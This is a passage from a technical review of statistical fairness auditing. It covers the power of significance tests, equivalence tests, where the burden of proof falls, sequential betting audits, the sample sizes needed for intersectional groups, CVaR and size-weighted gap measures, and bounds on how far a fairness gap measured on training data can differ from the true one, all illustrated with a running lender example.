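| 5 points | 16% | 42% | 77% |
| 10 points | 42% | 91% | over 99% |
| 20 points | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 50 repayers, the test has a 42% chance of detecting a true 10-point shortfall, which falls to 28% after correcting for three groups. A measured shortfall has to be at least about 11 points to be significant, so if the true shortfall is 5 points, any significant measurement of it will be more than twice as large.

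Failing to find a gap in 50 positives therefore does not show that a classifier is fair, although published methods sometimes treat it that way. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) test whether a regression model's errors have the same distribution in every group, and they declare the model fair if the test does not reject this hypothesis. A company could pass such an audit by supplying very few records.

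Collecting more positives would reduce the uncertainty in a measured gap, but true labels are often expensive. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that also uses unlabelled records, by estimating their missing outcomes. A lender could use it to include applicants whose loans are not yet due, if the lender can predict repayment well enough.

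### Showing that a gap is small

To show that a gap is below a tolerance, the auditor has to reverse the usual null hypothesis. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the auditor looks for evidence against it. Schuirmann introduced the method in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two medicines act alike. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) adapted it to price audits.

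The auditor calculates a 90% interval for the deviation and checks whether all of it lies between minus and plus the tolerance. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction, at 5% each. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance, fail if it lies entirely outside, and insufficient information otherwise. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender would get these results:

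| Group | 90% interval for the deviation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.002 to +0.030 | Pass |
| B | −0.061 to +0.013 | Insufficient information |
| C | −0.207 to −0.001 | Insufficient information |

Group A's interval lies above zero but well within the tolerance. With enough data, an ordinary significance test would flag almost any classifier, even if its gap were too small to matter. With an equivalence test, a larger sample makes it easier for an acceptable classifier to pass.

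A classifier passes the fairness-gap test only if every group passes its own test. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because a classifier can wrongly pass only if the group that exceeds the tolerance passes its test, which happens at most about 5% of the time. An auditor who wants to prove a violation does need the correction, because a false alarm in any one group would wrongly fail the classifier.

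Group C would need many more repayers. If its TPR equalled everyone else's at 0.80 and it still supplied 5% of all repayers, it would need at least about 165 to have any chance of passing, because with fewer the interval would be wider than the tolerance allows. It would need about 520 for an 80% chance. The requirement grows quickly as the true deviation approaches the tolerance. In Huang and Hooker's formula, the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the two, so a deviation of 0.04 would need four times as many records as one of 0.03.

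Huang and Hooker tried their approach on car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, testing whether areas with similar risks paid similar prices. All 34 companies failed, and mostly non-white areas paid $34 to $158 more a year than comparable white areas. They present this as an illustration, partly because the data describe areas instead of individual customers. They also require the auditor to fix the tolerance, the significance level and the sampling plan in advance, since an auditor who chose them afterwards could influence the result.

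### Who should bear the burden of proof

The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits when data are scarce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this choice to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a company's system complies, too little evidence leaves that presumption in place, so the company has little reason to supply more. If the auditor presumes that the system doesn't comply, the company has to produce enough data to prove that it does.

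The paper's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to the paper, the law requires statistically significant audits without specifying the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is compliance, employers gain by disclosing as little as possible, and even a fair tool could never satisfy the requirement, because a test cannot confirm its null hypothesis.

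*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) calls the two positions the optimist's and the pessimist's, and applies them to a minimum standard for every group instead of a gap. The optimist credits a model with the highest level of performance that the data do not rule out for any group, and the pessimist with the highest level that the data establish for every group. With one-sided 95% confidence limits on the lender's TPRs, the optimist would credit the classifier with 0.81 and the pessimist with 0.59, both of which are group C's limits.

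Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the optimist's approach may discourage companies from collecting data, since more data about a badly served group can only expose the problem. They did not see this effect in experiments on 18 datasets, because models trained on more data performed better and the optimist's figure tended to rise. This is reassuring for a developer who uses new data to improve the model, but it is little evidence about a company that has a finished model and is deciding how many records to give an auditor, where the incentive to withhold data seems strongest.

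Under the pessimist's approach, a small lender with 50 repayers from group C would fail however fairly it treated them, and might respond by merging that group with a larger one or avoiding the market. Huang and Hooker still place the burden on the firm, but under their rules insufficient information leads to more data collection or to a procedure agreed in advance. This seems a sensible compromise where the firm controls the data, provided the procedure has a deadline. Without one, a firm could remain in the insufficient-information category indefinitely.

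### Audits that run over time

Many auditors check a system repeatedly as new records arrive, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests each month's new data at the 5% level, a classifier with no true gap has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Stopping as soon as the result becomes significant also raises this chance.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by imagining a gambler who bets that the classifier is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. Each round reveals the classifier's decisions on two repayers, one from each group, and multiplies her wealth by

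$$1+\lambda\,(\hat Y_0-\hat Y_1),$$

where Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and λ is a stake she chooses before seeing the result. If the TPRs are equal, her expected wealth stays at 1 whatever she stakes, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore look after every round and declare the classifier unfair as soon as her wealth reaches 20.

Even with this flexibility, the test needs enough data. If the TPRs are 0.81 outside group C and 0.70 inside it, the best stake is about 0.29. The gambler's wealth then grows by 29% when the classifier approves only the outsider and shrinks by 29% when it approves only the member of group C. Even with this stake, it would typically take about 180 pairs for the wealth to reach 20, but the lender has only 50 repayers from group C.

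To allow for a tolerance ε, the gambler splits her money between two bets, one for each direction, and each payoff subtracts ε from the difference. The number of rounds needed then grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance between the true difference and the tolerance. Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated permutation tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. The permutation tests raised far too many false alarms without a correction, and were usually slower than betting with one.

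*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes a wider family of such methods, including confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every sample size simultaneously. An auditor could use one to answer both questions, stopping when the interval excludes zero or lies entirely within the tolerance. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends sequential testing to several streams of data, with guarantees about how long a test takes on average.

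Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested a sequential audit of equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.05. After each record, the auditor compares how well the data fit a TPR gap above the tolerance and one below it, and stops when one fits sufficiently better. They ran the audit 20 times on each of several income models, comparing the TPRs of men and women.

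| Data | True difference in TPR | Judged acceptable | Judged a violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey | 0.009 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| California survey | 0.020 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Adult | 0.075 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Adult | 0.082 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

The audits usually failed to detect the two violations on the Adult data, despite using about 2,500 to 2,750 positives on average. A single comparison at the end was correct every time on those data, but only because it used all 3,362 positives in the pool from which the researchers had calculated the true difference.

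Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error rates for their stopping rule, and the percentages are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Using the model's scores as well as its decisions sped up the audits of the two acceptable models but left those of the two models in violation mostly inconclusive.

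## Auditing many groups at once

An auditor who checks sex and race separately can miss unfairness that appears only when the two are combined. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example. Half of a population are women and half are Black, sex and race are unrelated, and a classifier approves only Black men and white women. If qualified people are equally common in every group, the TPR is 0.5 for men, women, Black people and white people, so the fairness gap is zero by both sex and race. But the TPR is 1 for Black men and white women and 0 for Black women and white men, so the gap across the four combinations is 0.5.

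Researchers call such combined groups intersectional, after the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 term for the overlapping discrimination that Black women face. These groups are much harder to audit than the lender's three groups because there are many more of them and most are small.

### How combining attributes empties groups

The number of groups is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. Four racial categories, four age bands and two genders make 32 groups, and ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024. The diabetes data that Herlihy and colleagues used for their regression method show how quickly the groups empty:

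| Group | Patients in a sample of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Women | 2,689 |
| Women over 80 | 620 |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 |

Nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients. A TPR is estimated from even fewer, because it uses only the positives. If one patient in ten returned to hospital, a group of six patients would more likely than not include no positives.

Even in a larger dataset, groups become small once enough attributes are combined. In the Adult census data, *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* counted 9,216 people in the smaller gender group. Adding nationality, with only two values, cut the smallest group to 963, and then adding race cut it to 5. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, divided patients into 78 groups. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

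### How many positives the fairness gap requires

The joint bound for all groups depends on the number of positives in the smallest group. With K groups of equal size, that number is n/K, so an auditor who uses this bound needs at least K times as many positives in total as one group requires. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this increase.

Suppose an auditor knows that the gap is either exactly zero or at least ε, and only has to say which. This is easier than estimating the gap, but with K equal groups and randomly drawn people, the auditor still needs on the order of K/ε² positives.

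The proof compares two possible populations. In one, every group has a TPR of 0.5. In the other, a single group has a TPR slightly above 0.5 + ε and the rest have 0.5, which makes that group's deviation ε. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Only one positive in K comes from the unusual group, so the auditor has to draw on the order of K/ε² positives.

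To make this exact, the paper uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single person drawn from each of the two populations, the squared distance is at most 4ε²/K. A result called Le Cam's lemma converts this into a limit on every possible test:

$$2\,P_{\text{error}} \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{K}\right)^{n}\right]}.$$

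P_error is the average of the probability of raising a false alarm and the probability of missing a real gap, so random guessing gives a P_error of 0.5.

With 100 groups and ε = 0.1, the fraction 2ε²/K is 0.0002. For 1,000 positives, the calculation is

$$(1-0.0002)^{1000}=0.819,\qquad \sqrt{2\times 0.181}=0.602,\qquad P_{\text{error}}\ge\frac{1-0.602}{2}=0.20.$$

Every test therefore errs at least about 20% of the time. Getting the error down to 1% takes at least about 3,270 positives.

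These figures are minimums, and real tests need far more. By the normal approximation, an auditor who already knew which group to suspect would need about 520 positives from that group for a 1% error, or 52,000 in total. An auditor who had to check all 100 groups would need more than 90,000 in total.

With enough attributes, no test is reliable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate that with 50,000 samples, 18 yes-or-no attributes and ε = 0.1, every test errs at least 45% of the time, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

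### Averaging over the worst-treated groups

Since the fairness gap is so expensive to test, Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose testing a more lenient measure. They borrow conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) from finance, where it means the average loss in the worst cases. The auditor gives each group a weight w_a, with the weights adding up to one, and chooses a number α between 0 and 1. The measure is the average absolute deviation of the worst-treated groups whose weights add up to 1 − α:

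$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\;\max_{Q:\ \sum_{a\in Q}w_a\le 1-\alpha}\ \sum_{a\in Q}w_a\,|D_a|.$$

Here Q is a set of groups, and D_a is group a's deviation from the weighted average of the group TPRs. With 100 equal groups and α = 0.9, CVaR is the average deviation of the ten worst groups. With α = 0 it is the average over all 100, and with α = 0.99 it is the fairness gap. CVaR never exceeds the fairness gap, so evidence that CVaR is at least ε is also evidence that the fairness gap is at least ε.

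**The estimator.** The test does not estimate CVaR directly. It estimates V, the weighted variance of the group TPRs, which is related to CVaR by

$$V=\sum_a w_a D_a^2\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha^2.$$

The inequality holds because the average squared deviation of the worst groups is at least the square of their average deviation, and those groups carry at most 1 − α of the weight. V is zero if all the TPRs are equal, and at least (1 − α)ε² if CVaR is at least ε.

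With n_a positives sampled from group a, of whom the classifier approves k_a, the estimator is

$$\hat V=\sum_a \frac{w_a}{\Pr(n_a\ge 2)}\cdot\frac{k_a(k_a-1)}{n_a(n_a-1)}\;-\;\left(\sum_a\frac{w_a}{\Pr(n_a\ge 1)}\cdot\frac{k_a}{n_a}\right)^{2}.$$

The first sum estimates the average squared TPR. Squaring k_a/n_a would overestimate it in small groups. If the TPR is 0.5 and the sample has two people from the group, the squared rate averages 0.375 instead of 0.25. The fraction with k_a − 1 is the share of pairs in which the classifier approved both people, and it averages exactly 0.25 in this example. Groups with too few people count as zero, and dividing by the probability of having enough people compensates for this on average.

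In the threshold test, the auditor reports unfairness if V̂ is at least (1 − α)ε²/2, halfway between the two values the test has to distinguish. For α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0005.

**The square root.** This test needs pairs of people from the same group, but it doesn't need an accurate TPR for any one group. Pairs accumulate quickly, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. A random sample of n people from K equal groups contains about n²/(2K) pairs, so 512 people from 1,024 groups give about 128. The number of people required for a given number of pairs therefore grows with √K. For equal groups, the bound is on the order of

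$$\frac{\sqrt K}{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\,\varepsilon^4}.$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that no test of CVaR on randomly drawn people can improve on the √K. They recommend sampling groups of unequal weight in proportion to w_a^(2/3), so a group with a thousandth of another's weight supplies a hundredth as many people. This replaces the √K in the first term with a quantity that is never larger, but it can increase the second term.

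The second term is a serious limitation. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is a million, while K/ε² is 100 × K. If we ignore the constants, CVaR needs fewer samples only when there are more than about 11,000 groups.

**A sample size that does not depend on K.** An auditor who can choose whom to sample can also remove the square root. The auditor selects groups at random, with probability proportional to their weight, and samples exactly two positives from each. A random sample of 1,000 people from a million equal groups would probably contain at most one pair from the same group, but 1,000 people chosen this way form 500 pairs. The required number of samples is on the order of 1/((1 − α)²ε⁴), however many groups there are.

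The guarantee holds only if every weight is below a small constant times ε⁴. Even if that constant were 1, ε = 0.1 would require at least 10,000 groups. The constant in the proof is also so large that it implies more than 25 billion samples for α = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 1% error.

The method did much better in simulations. These divided people into 1,024 equal groups and gave a randomly chosen fifth of the groups an approval rate of 0.05 and the rest 0.50. Sampling in pairs separated fair from unfair classifiers almost perfectly with 100 people, while none of the other methods did so with 1,500. But this is close to an ideal case for CVaR, because about 200 groups were treated very badly. A single badly treated group would be much harder to detect.

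### What the average can miss

If 99 of 100 equal groups have a TPR of 0.80 and one has 0.60, the overall TPR is 0.798 and the fairness gap is 0.198. CVaR with α = 0.9 averages this deviation with nine deviations of 0.002, giving 0.022. The variance V is 0.0004, below the threshold of 0.0005, so the classifier would normally pass the test even with unlimited data.

As the number of groups grows, an audit can pass even when one group is treated much worse than the rest. With 1,000 equal groups, a lender could approve only one in five of one group's good borrowers and four in five of everyone else's, and V would still be below the threshold. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook rare groups, and recommend the largest α that the auditor's data can support. They think such failures should be rare in practice, but that is hard to know because this kind of audit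 would not reveal them.

Their comparison of the two measures also seems too favourable to CVaR. They conclude that 50,000 samples are enough to test CVaR reliably across 25 yes-or-no attributes, but enough to test the fairness gap across fewer than 18. Both figures come from lower bounds, which can show that every test must fail but not that any test succeeds. Twenty-five attributes make about 34 million groups. If these were equal in size, a random sample of 50,000 people would contain only about 37 pairs of people from the same group, far too few for the paper's own test.

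### Weighting the gap by group size

Kearns and colleagues relax the requirement differently. They multiply each group's deviation by the group's size and require the result to stay below a limit γ. They work with false-positive rates, but the same approach applies to TPRs. With group shares measured among the positives, the condition is

$$\pi_a\,|D_a|\le\gamma\quad\text{for every group } a.$$

For the lender, this reverses the order of the groups:

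| Group | Group share | Absolute deviation | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.104 | 0.005 |

Multiplying the last column by the 1,000 repayers shows that the classifier approves about 11 more people in group A than it would at the overall rate, and about 5 fewer in group C. The size-weighted gap therefore measures how many people a disparity affects, while the fairness gap measures how large the disparity is for each member of the group.

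The weight makes estimation feasible because it removes the small denominator. Among the positives,

$$\pi_a D_a=\Pr(\text{in group } a \text{ and approved})-\pi_a\times\text{TPR}.$$

Each probability on the right is an average over all n positives, so a small group's estimate is no noisier than a large one's. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then limit the error for every group at once, and the number of positives required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. An auditor needs about 53,100 positives to estimate the first probability to within 0.01 for 1,024 groups at once with 95% confidence, and about 87,800 for a million groups.

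The groups may also overlap, so the same person can count as a woman, a Black person and a Black woman. There may even be infinitely many groups, provided the family of rules defining them has a limited VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the rules can divide up a dataset. Some limit is necessary because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong.

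The worst group can be hard to find even with enough data. Checking a million groups one by one is slow, and Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no fast method is known to work in every case. But their proof also points to a practical method. The auditor trains a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If this model does better than a constant guess, the people it predicts will be approved, or those it predicts will be refused, form a group with a size-weighted gap. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regression on a dataset about communities and crime that had 18 protected attributes.

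*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes a related measure, whose data requirement grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes. It compares two populations and finds the group whose share differs most between them. For the lender, the two populations could be approved and refused repayers. Group C makes up 4.4% of the approved repayers and 7.7% of the refused ones, a difference of 0.033. This difference equals group C's size-weighted gap divided by TPR × (1 − TPR), so the measure discounts small groups in the same way.

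### The objection to size weights

If a group supplies 1% of the positives and the overall TPR is 0.80, a classifier could refuse every good borrower in the group and have a size-weighted gap of only 0.008. It would pass an audit with γ = 0.01, even though intersectional audits exist largely to protect such groups.

Kearns and colleagues reply that an auditor must be allowed to ignore very small groups for statistical reasons. This is true, but the weight also discounts groups that the auditor could have measured. A stricter limit doesn't solve this problem. Keeping the 1% group's deviation within 0.05 requires γ = 0.0005, and measuring its size-weighted gap that precisely takes as much data as measuring the deviation itself, because the weight shrinks the deviation and its standard error by the same factor.

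Himmelreich and colleagues argue that measures which "lower the fairness bar" to make estimation possible risk being morally inadequate. They are equally critical of measures that combine noisy estimates as if they were exact. Their objection seems right if an auditor reports only a size-weighted gap. It is weaker if the auditor uses the gap to search a very large number of groups and then tests the important small ones separately.

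### What to do with very small groups

The easiest solution is to drop every group below a minimum size. In the *KAISEN* audit, a minimum of 500 patients would remove 54 of the 78 groups. A minimum gives companies another reason to withhold records.

No single minimum group size is right for every audit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates, for each group size, how extreme a group's outcomes must be to count as significant. The same reasoning works for TPRs. If everyone else's TPR is 0.80 and a group has five positives, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a shortfall only if the classifier rejects at least four of them. If the group's true TPR were 0.40, the test would detect the shortfall only about a third of the time. Detecting a TPR above 0.80 would take at least 14 positives, even if the classifier approved all of them.

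*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point where statistical uncertainty is larger than the disparity. It proposes a summary measure that counts only the part of each group's disparity that sampling error cannot plausibly explain, instead of setting a minimum group size.

The measure averages one value per group: the distance from zero to the nearer end of the group's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. An interval from −0.20 to −0.04 contributes 0.04. The lender's three intervals all include zero, so its score would be 0. An auditor could push almost any classifier's score towards zero by dividing people into ever smaller groups, so the score means little without the number of groups whose intervals include zero.

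Merging groups keeps everyone in the audit, but it can hide a low TPR in one of them. If one group has 20 positives and a TPR of 0.60, and another has 30 and a TPR of 0.90, the merged group has a TPR of 0.78 and looks ordinary. Merging can never increase the population gap, because the merged group's deviation is a weighted average of the original groups' deviations. Herlihy and colleagues criticise catch-all categories such as "other" for this reason. The practice is common even in research on intersectional fairness. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* merged Native Americans with "other" in the Adult data, and merged both Asian and Native American people with "other" in the COMPAS data.

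**Sampling small groups more heavily** is the only one of the four options that adds information about the groups themselves. When a group's TPR is near 0.8, a margin of 0.05 requires 246 positives from that group. Hispanic women over 80 made up 0.12% of Herlihy and colleagues' sample. If they also made up 0.12% of the positives, a random sample would need about 205,000 positives to include 246 from this group. Taking 246 positives from each of the 32 groups would require only 7,872 in total.

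Even with targeted sampling, the total sample size grows in proportion to the number of groups, K. The auditor also has to know people's groups in advance, and a hospital may not have 246 such patients.

**Borrowing strength by regression.** A regression can estimate a small group's rate partly from related groups, which is a form of shrinkage. Herlihy and colleagues' model has an indicator for each race, age band and gender, and another for each of the 32 combinations. A penalty keeps the indicators' effects small unless the data support larger ones. With no penalty, the model reproduces the raw rates, and with a very large penalty, it gives every group the same rate. With a moderate penalty, it can estimate the rate for elderly Hispanic women mostly from other elderly people, other Hispanic people and other women.

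*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* tested a similar hierarchical regression by predicting the outcomes of new people in each group. On the Adult data, the regression's advantage over raw group frequencies was about five times as large with a tenth of the training data as with all of it. On the COMPAS data, the advantage was small in both cases.

Regression works best when the effects of race, age and gender are additive. In the example of Black men and white women, an additive model would predict a TPR of 0.5 for all four groups and miss the differences between them. Including an indicator for each combination lets the model correct this, but the penalty will usually suppress the correction in a very small group.

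Herlihy and colleagues analysed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated the snippets as independent, the combination of race and gender appeared to affect errors beyond the separate effects of each. When they averaged the errors for each speaker, they still found differences by race and by gender, but no longer had evidence of an additional effect for the combination. They note that such an effect may still exist. Settling the question would take recordings from more speakers, since further snippets from the same 105 people would add little.

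## Why the gap on the training set can be too small

Developers often measure the fairness gap on the same records they used to train the classifier. The standard errors, bounds and tests for fresh data do not apply to this measurement, because they assume that the developer fixed the classifier before drawing the sample. Training instead fits the classifier to the sample, and the resulting classifier makes few mistakes on those records, or makes mistakes that happen to be spread evenly across their groups.

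Suppose the lender has 20 candidate classifiers, and in the population each has a TPR for group C that is 10 percentage points below its overall TPR. With 50 repayers from group C, each measured deviation has a standard error of about 6 points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the smallest of the 20 absolute deviations averages only about 1.3 points. A lender who picks that candidate measures almost no gap, but group C's repayers still face a 10-point shortfall. Real candidates share many of their mistakes, which weakens the effect, but a training algorithm usually searches through far more than 20 candidates.

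### Two errors in opposite directions

To see how far the training gap can be from the population gap, it helps to put a third quantity between them. The expected fresh gap is the average gap that the trained classifier would have on new samples with the same group sizes as the training set. Then

$$\text{population gap} = \text{training gap} + \underbrace{(\text{expected fresh gap} - \text{training gap})}_{\text{fairness overfitting}} - \underbrace{(\text{expected fresh gap} - \text{population gap})}_{\text{upward bias}}.$$

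The upward bias is never negative, because the classifier is fixed once training is over, so Jensen's inequality applies. Fairness overfitting is usually positive, so the two errors usually act in opposite directions.

Say that training produces a classifier with a TPR of 0.84 in all three of the lender's groups (588 of 700, 210 of 250 and 42 of 50). The training gap is zero, and this is compatible with very different populations:

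| Population TPRs for A, B and C | Expected fresh gap | Population gap | Fairness overfitting | Upward bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 0.82, 0.78, 0.70 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.005 |

In the top row, the two errors cancel and the training gap is exactly right. A developer who measured a test gap of 0.047 might conclude that the training gap was wrong, when the error is in the test gap. In the bottom row, the errors barely cancel, and the training gap understates a serious disparity. On average, the difference between a test gap and a training gap therefore overstates the training gap's error, most of all when the classifier is fair.

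Fitting can also make the training gap too large. Chang and Shokri trained decision trees on law school records without a fairness constraint. The gap between white and non-white people averaged 0.236 in training and 0.165 on test data. The trees had memorised one group more thoroughly than the other. Among people with a negative label, the trees correctly classified 70% of one group and 43% of the other in training, but 29% and 11% on test data. Because no constraint pushed the training gap towards zero, overfitting could make it too large or too small.

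### A bound that covers every model

One way to make a training gap trustworthy is to show that the measured gap is close to the population gap for every model the algorithm could have returned. It then doesn't matter how the algorithm chose. For a finite set of M models, this takes only a small change to the joint bound for a fixed classifier. With K groups there are now M(K + 1) rates to control, so each rate gets a failure probability of δ/(M(K + 1)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

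$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2(K+1)/\delta)+\ln M}{2\,n_{\min}}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2(K+1)/\delta)+\ln M}{2\,n}}.$$

The only new term is ln M. The table gives the resulting margins for the lender's three groups at 95% confidence.

| Number of models | 1,000 repayers, 50 from group C | 10,000 repayers, 500 from C | 100,000 repayers, 5,000 from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
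| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, the margin for a million models is only about twice the margin for one. But with 50 positives in the smallest group, the margin is 0.53, so a training gap of zero barely constrains the population gap, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.53.

M also has to count every model that the algorithm could have returned on another dataset, so it is usually enormous. A scoring rule with ten weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2³²⁰ forms, which makes ln M 222. With 50 positives, the first square root alone is then 1.5, which is more than the largest possible gap of 1.

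### Measuring how flexible the models are

Most of those 2³²⁰ rules make identical decisions about the 50 people in group C, so counting them separately is wasteful. The VC dimension d gets round this. It limits the number of different ways in which the models can divide n_a people to about (en_a/d)^d, whatever the number of models. The margin is then of the order of √(d/n_a), apart from logarithmic factors. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for its measure of equal opportunity, where the largest error over all decision rules is of the order of

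$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}.$$

Here n is the size of the whole sample, so the effect of a small group appears only in the constants that the formula omits. For the lender that effect is large. A linear rule with ten features has a VC dimension of 11, and √(11/50) is 0.47 before multiplying by any constants.

Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the data themselves. Toss a fair coin for each of the n_a people, find the model whose decisions best match the coins, and average the quality of the match over many rounds of tossing. A single fixed model scores zero, because it cannot adapt to the coins. A set of models that can produce any pattern of decisions scores about one half. *The Double-Edged Sword of Knowledge Transfer* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, uses this measure to bound the error in each group's average outcome by

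$$2\,\mathfrak R_{n_a}+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_a}},$$

where 𝔑 stands for the Rademacher complexity, written ℜ in the formula, and B is the largest possible outcome. Adding the margins of two groups then bounds the error in the gap between them. If a neural network can memorise all 50 of group C's repayers, the first term is already about 1, and the bound is useless.

Soon after equal opportunity appeared, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, addressed the finite-sample question that Hardt and colleagues had left aside. They pointed out that equal rates in a sample almost never mean equal rates in the population, and that a sample may not allow equal rates other than 0 or 1. This happens, for example, when one group has two positives and the other has three. They therefore required the rates to be equal only within a tolerance, and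 proved how quickly a fixed classifier's measured gap approaches the true one as the sample grows.

More importantly, they showed that minimising training error subject to a limit on the training gap does not make the best use of the data, and they proposed correcting the model afterwards on separate records. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) similarly explains that the fairness guarantee from constrained training weakens as the set of models becomes more complex, so the trained model can be accurate and still highly discriminatory.

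A developer who has a good idea in advance of which models are plausible can pay less than ln M. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* generalises a bound that Oneto and colleagues published in 2020 for equal opportunity. The developer spreads probability over the models before seeing any data, and training then shifts that probability. For groups a and b, with probability at least 1 − δ,

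$$\text{population gap}\le\text{training gap}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(4\sqrt{n_a}/\delta)}{2n_a}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(4\sqrt{n_b}/\delta)}{2n_b}}.$$

KL measures how far training has shifted the probability. If the developer starts with an even spread over a million models and training selects a single one, KL is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, the same as before. If training ends with an even spread over 1,000 of them, KL is 6.9. The bound applies to a classifier that draws a model at random for each decision. Few lenders would want to use one, but the paper also derives bounds for ordinary classifiers. KL appears in full for each group, so a small group still accounts for most of the margin.

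### How much the model depends on its data

A flexible algorithm does not have to use all its flexibility. If it returned nearly the same model whatever the training set, there would be little overfitting, however many models it could have returned in principle. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, base their bounds on this dependence. They begin with demographic parity and two groups, and define the measured gap of a model w on a dataset S as

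$$\ell(w,S)=\left|\frac{1}{n_0+2}\sum_{\text{group }0} f(w,x_i)-\frac{1}{n_1+2}\sum_{\text{group }1} f(w,x_i)\right|,$$

where f is the model's output, between 0 and 1, and n₀ and n₁ are here the numbers of all people in the two groups. The fairness generalization error is the average of this gap on a fresh dataset of the same size, minus its average on the training set.

Laakom and colleagues call the fresh average the "fairness-population risk", a name that is easy to misread. It is the expected fresh gap, so it includes the upward bias and is positive even for a perfectly fair model. Their error therefore measures only fairness overfitting. A bound on this error also gives an upper limit for the average population gap, since that gap is at most the expected fresh gap, but it does not determine how far below the limit the population gap lies.

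Adding 2 to each group size prevents division by zero, but it also has the same effect as adding two refused people to each group. If 80% of people are approved in both a group of 700 and a group of 50, the formula gives rates of 0.798 and 0.769, a gap of about 0.03 even though the actual rates are equal. This distortion affects the training and fresh gaps alike, so it mostly cancels in the error.

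**The bound.** The argument has three steps:

1. Replacing one person in the dataset changes the measured gap by at most β = 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2).
2. The Efron–Stein inequality, which adds up the effects of changing each record in turn, then limits the variance of the measured gap to nE[β²]/4.
3. The less the gap varies between datasets, the less an algorithm can gain by adapting to one of them. How much it adapts depends on the mutual information I between the model and the training records, which is the amount that knowing the model reveals about those records.

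With the whole training set, the result is

$$\text{fairness generalization error}\le\sqrt{\frac n2\;\mathbb E\big[\beta^2\big]\;I}.$$

If the model contains no information about its training records, I is zero and so is the bound. The bound also depends on group balance through β, which is smallest when the groups are equally large. For 1,000 people split evenly, the bound is 0.09 × √I. For a split of 950 and 50, it is 0.45 × √I, five times as large for the same I.

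The proof has a weak point between the last two steps. It cites Hoeffding's lemma, which requires a bounded quantity, but step 2 bounds only the variance, and a quantity with a small variance can still take rare extreme values. When the group sizes are fixed in advance, McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of the same form, so the proof can probably be repaired in that case.

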